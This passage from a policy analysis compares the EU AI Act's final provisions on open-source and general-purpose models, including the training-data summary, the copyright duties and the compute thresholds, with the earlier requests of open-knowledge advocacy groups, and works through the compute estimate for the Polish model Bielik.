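The July paper listed the summary of copyrighted training data as one of the baseline duties. COMMUNIA and Creative Commons gave the subject more attention in their 23 October statement, which Centrum Cyfrowe also signed. They welcomed a proposal to make developers disclose the copyright policies they followed during training. They were less happy with the proposed "detailed summary" of the training data because nobody had made clear what it should contain, and they wanted an independent body such as the AI Office to work out the process.

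The signatories did not explain why a publisher could check opt-outs without a list of every item. One possible reason is that publishers usually opt out for a whole website, so they may need to know only whether and when a developer copied their site. In its introduction to the statement, COMMUNIA said that transparency should help people understand whether developers respect opt-outs. A summary too vague to show this would therefore not have met COMMUNIA's own standard.

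Knowing which websites a developer copied is less useful to a novelist whose book was in a pirated collection. Akin Gump's *Writers Plead for Transparency Obligations on Generative AI* (2023) reports that four days before the statement, organisations of European writers, publishers and booksellers had accused developers of illegally using millions of books. Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency* reports that in November, fifteen groups representing journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters asked lawmakers to make companies prove that their training had complied with the law. This would have shifted the burden of proof from authors to developers, a change the October statement did not propose.

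Centrum Cyfrowe signed the October statement, and its signature is much better evidence of what it thought about that text than its membership of COMMUNIA. Neither Centrum Cyfrowe nor COMMUNIA signed the July paper, so membership cannot link the foundation to it. Both texts ask for lighter duties for open-source developers, but the October statement does not include the July paper's two layers or its commercial-use test.

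### A form for the training-data summary

The final Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary and leaves the AI Office to design the form. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024) published a proposal, *Sufficiently detailed?*, in June 2024. Zuzanna Warso and Keller wrote for Open Future, and Maximilian Gahntz for the Mozilla Foundation.

Warso and colleagues argued that the summary should serve many people besides copyright holders. Someone might want to find out whether a developer had used their personal data, and a firm building on a model could test it for bias better if it knew what the training data was. They also thought that secrecy helped large companies keep out competitors, partly by making it easier to obtain favourable licences from publishers. They accepted that trade secrets deserve some protection but not that they are a general excuse for secrecy.

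Under their draft form, providers would have to name every dataset, state its share of the total and explain where it came from. For licensed material, they would name the source and say whether the licence was exclusive. For material scraped from the web, they would describe how they collected it and list the top 5 per cent of domains, or 100,000 domains, separately for text, images and video. They would also give the dates of the data and explain how they respected opt-outs.

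After a workshop with people from industry, universities and civil society, the three published a revised version in September, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (2024). They dropped the questions about ethical review and asked for figures on linguistic and regional diversity only where feasible. They also added the names of the crawlers, which matter for opt-outs because a site owner can use robots.txt to block crawlers by name. A newspaper could look for its site in the list, then compare the crawler and the dates with its robots.txt file. This gives large publishers much of what they need without the item-by-item list that the October signatories opposed. Small websites would probably not make the list, so their owners would learn almost nothing.

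The AI Office published its official form in July 2025. In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso recognised the blueprint's classification of data sources in the form but found much of the detail missing. The form asks for the top 10 per cent of domains, and its wording may allow a single list for all types of content. Warso warned that text sites could then fill the list and hide where a model's images came from.

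Warso and colleagues included no simpler version for small developers, although the October statement had asked for lighter burdens on them. So far, small developers seem to manage the official form well. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, about seven months before the AI Office could start enforcing the duty. The open Swiss model family Apertus scored 93 per cent for transparency, and the Polish model Bielik scored 88 per cent. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 per cent, though Microsoft may not have meant the document as its official summary.

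Five early volunteers are not a fair sample, since developers who already keep good records are the most likely to publish first. Gahntz, who helped write the blueprint, also had some interest in showing that such forms are workable. The official form is less demanding than the blueprint, so good scores on it do not prove that small developers could have completed the version Open Future wanted.

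## How the final law compares with the requests

The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, at least partly met almost all of the open-knowledge groups' requests. It met three in full, all from the October 2023 statement, and rejected one outright.

In the table, "the six" are EleutherAI, Open Future and the four other organisations behind the July 2023 paper. "The October signatories" are Centrum Cyfrowe, COMMUNIA, Creative Commons and its Italian chapter.

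| Request | Who asked | Where in the Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt open models if their developers publish what other firms need | Open Future, January 2023 | Article 53(2) | Partly met: covers two duties of four |
| Exempt open general-purpose models from most of the Act | Open Future and seven others, April 2023 | Articles 2(12) and 53(2) | Partly met: the broad exclusion covers systems, not models |
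| Disclose training data for every type of AI system | Open Future, May 2023 | Article 53(1)(d) | Partly met: general-purpose models only |
| Define "AI component" | The six | Recital 103 | Partly met: explained in a recital, not defined in an article |
| No duties for posting components in public repositories | The six | Recital 103 | Partly met: posting is not in itself "monetisation" |
| No duty on open-source suppliers to help firms downstream | The six | Article 25(4) | Partly met: tools and components, but not models |
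| An AI Office that coordinates regulators and involves open-source developers | The six | Articles 64 to 67 | Partly met: a board of member states coordinates, and no seat is reserved for open source |
| Allow limited real-world testing in research | The six | Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 60 | Partly met: only for pure research or under a formal plan |
| Baseline duties for all foundation models, open or closed | The six | Article 53 | Partly met: the training-data summary applies to all, documentation does not |
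| Extra duties only for commercial models or those above a threshold | The six | Articles 51 and 55 | Partly met: a threshold, but no commercial test |
| Lighter transparency duties for open-source, small and non-commercial developers | The October signatories | Article 53(2) | Partly met: open source only |
| Make developers disclose their copyright policies | The October signatories | Article 53(1)(c) | Partly met: they must have a policy but need not publish it |
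| Openness about all training data, without an itemised list | The October signatories | Article 53(1)(d), recital 107 | Met |
| Let a body such as the AI Office work out the summary | The October signatories | Article 53(1)(d) | Met |
| Leave the two TDM exceptions alone | The October signatories | Article 53(1)(c) | Met |
| Drop the exemption for open models | Open Future, December 2023 | Article 53(2) | Not met |

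### Systems, components and research

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5, or subject to transparency duties under Article 50. Article 50 covers chatbots and programs that generate text, images, audio or video, which is most of what people build with general-purpose models. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for Linux Foundation Europe, points out that the exemption therefore covers only systems with little or no risk, such as spam filters. The Act hardly regulates those anyway, and almost the only duty they escape is Article 4's requirement that providers help their staff understand AI.

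The exclusion has since narrowed. In July 2026 the EU adopted the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and apply even to openly licensed systems because they are part of Article 5. They can also apply to an ordinary image generator if it foreseeably produces such images and its provider has not taken reasonable precautions. According to the recitals, what a provider can do about later misuse depends on how it released the system, including whether the release was open source. This helps developers who cannot recall downloaded copies, but it makes safeguards before release more important.

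Article 25(4) requires a company that sells a high-risk system to make a written agreement with whoever supplies its parts, setting out what information and technical help the supplier will provide. Suppliers of open-source tools and components are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose model. The omnibus named AI models among the parts covered and added fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A developer whom Article 53(2) exempts from writing documentation for other firms might therefore have to agree by contract to provide some of it. It is unclear how volunteers could sign agreements with companies that download their model without telling them. The rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25.

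The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the omnibus left the original research exclusions unchanged. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models made and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, except testing in real-world conditions, a restriction the six had wanted to relax. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems under a formal plan, which is little help to a group that wants to put a chatbot demo online. A university could rely on Article 2(6) if the demo served only research, but a project that meant to offer its model to companies probably could not. That project would at least have to tell visitors that they were talking to a machine.

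The six also wanted certainty that uploading a model creates no duties. According to *Recital 103* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, making components available in an open repository is not in itself monetisation. This does not rule out that an uploaded model is on the market, and commercial supply counts even if it is free. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, a 2025 article from the Hugging Face community, concludes that development outside commercial activity is not covered. This would protect a group of hobbyists, but not a company that gives away a model to attract customers. Many projects fall between the two because they have public grants or company partners, and the Act does not define commercial activity.

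### What open models still have to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- (a) keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
- (b) give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- (c) have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs;
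- (d) publish a training-data summary on the AI Office's form.

Article 53(2) waives the obligations in Article 53(1)(a) and (b) for open-source models. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Providers of these models based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. Under recital 103, a provider that charges for the model or otherwise makes money from it loses these exemptions.

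The other two duties remain because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence does not necessarily reveal what a model was trained on or how its developer complied with copyright law. A developer that crawls the web must therefore use up-to-date technology to detect works whose rightsholders have opted out, and exclude them unless it has a licence. It must publish the summary after training. A university that trains under Article 3 of the Copyright Directive could argue that it has no opt-outs to respect, but Article 53 does not mention this.

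The Act differs from the July 2023 scheme, which would have made documentation, risk assessment and checks on data baseline duties for both open and closed models. The Act waives the documentation for open models and does not require a general risk assessment for any model without systemic risk. For most models, the law therefore requires less of developers than the open-source groups had proposed. The six groups had wanted to exempt non-commercial developers from other duties, such as quality management and registration in an EU database, and Article 53 requires neither from anyone.

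The final text matches the December 2023 deal as Keller described it at the time, waiving the same duties and keeping the same two. His request to drop the exemption failed. The outcome is closest to the idea Open Future borrowed from Mozilla in January 2023, an exemption in return for published information. But a firm may learn less from a model's weights and basic facts about it than from the documentation it would get under (b), particularly about the model's limitations.

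None of this helps providers of models with systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs, and the Commission can designate other models. Article 55 requires providers of all these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. They must also meet all four duties in Article 53, whatever the licence. For the largest models, this closes the July scheme's loophole for companies that give a model away.

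### A worked example: Bielik

Bielik 11B v2, which the SpeakLeash community released in August 2024, has about 11 billion parameters (another name for the weights). Its developers trained it on about 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. A common estimate of the computation needed for training is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 consists of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For Bielik this gives:

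6 × (11 × 10⁹) × (400 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a second, lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

| Threshold | FLOP | Bielik's training as a share | Tokens an 11-billion-parameter model would need |
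|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | 10²³ | 26 per cent | 1.5 trillion |
| Systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.26 per cent | 150 trillion |

Bielik is well below both thresholds, but the estimate covers only the training SpeakLeash added when it enlarged and retrained Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Under a separate test in the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. If they cannot find out or estimate the original's compute, the limit is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Bielik is only about a fifth below this limit, and training on another 105 billion tokens would have taken it over.

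On these figures, SpeakLeash probably has none of the duties in Article 53 for this model. That would have been less certain under the Commission's first proposal, which set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²². The Commission raised the threshold because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models typical of the ones the Act should cover. This change may matter more to small open developers than the open-source exemption, because they normally have no general-purpose duties for a model below the threshold.

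The threshold is only indicative, however, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. A model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually capable across a wide range of tasks. Recital 98 also suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, are general-purpose, and Bielik has 11 billion.

If Bielik counted as a general-purpose AI model, SpeakLeash's duties would depend on the model's licence. SpeakLeash released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use, and published the weights and a description of the model. This should qualify it for the open-source exemption, unless SpeakLeash's separate terms of use restrict what people may do with the model. Under the exemption, SpeakLeash would need only a copyright policy and a training-data summary. It already filters out pages whose owners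 have opted out, and there is a public summary for Bielik.

PLLuM's developers released some versions under Apache 2.0 and others under a licence that forbids commercial use. Osborne quotes recital 102, which requires that users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" a model. The non-commercial versions would not meet this requirement, so if they counted as general-purpose models, PLLuM's developers would have all four duties.

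### The rules in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models would include Bielik 11B v2. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

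Besides the guidelines, the Commission published two documents in July 2025 that matter to open-source developers. One is a voluntary code of practice, whose copyright chapter commits providers that sign it to obey robots.txt and not to bypass paywalls when they crawl the web. Providers can follow the code to show that they comply with Article 53, and those that do not must show it in another way. The other is the form for the training-data summary, which is compulsory for both open and closed models. Small companies can list the top 5 per cent of the domains they scraped, or 1,000 domains, instead of the top 10 per cent. The October signatories had wanted lighter duties for such developers but did not propose this rule.

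The 2026 omnibus did not change Articles 51, 53 and 55, so the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk threshold are the same as in 2024. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act, noting that such codes have "limited legal effect". It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For open-source developers, the most important changes are probably the new bans and the stricter supplier rule.

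### Matching text and influence

A match between a request and the Act does not show that the request had any effect. Recital 103 is perhaps the closest match in wording. The draft attached to the April 2023 letter contained almost the same test for what counts as making money from a component, including the exception for personal data used to improve security. But so did the Commission's September 2022 proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Parliament could have taken the wording from that proposal instead.

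Timing also makes other matches weak evidence of influence on the law. The Council had adopted its exclusion for scientific research in December 2022, seven months before the July paper praised it. Much of that paper asked negotiators to choose between passages that Parliament or the Council had already written, so almost any compromise would have matched some of its requests.

Other groups and governments, some far more powerful, pressed for the same changes. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, and a lighter regime for open models suited both them and Creative Commons. Writers and publishers campaigned for disclosure of training data to enforce their rights, while the October signatories wanted to protect the copyright exceptions. Both groups could claim the training-data summary as a success. Failed requests are just as hard to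 interpret, because a group that did not get what it wanted may still have prevented something worse.

A draft that changed soon after a particular group objected to it would be better evidence. Osborne gives an example from the code of practice. An early version of its documentation form required developers to have an acceptable-use policy, which many open-source projects lack. The third draft, in March 2025, let developers answer that they had none, and Osborne credits the change to "input from open source advocates". He was writing for an organisation that represents open-source developers, but he identifies a specific change and who asked for it.
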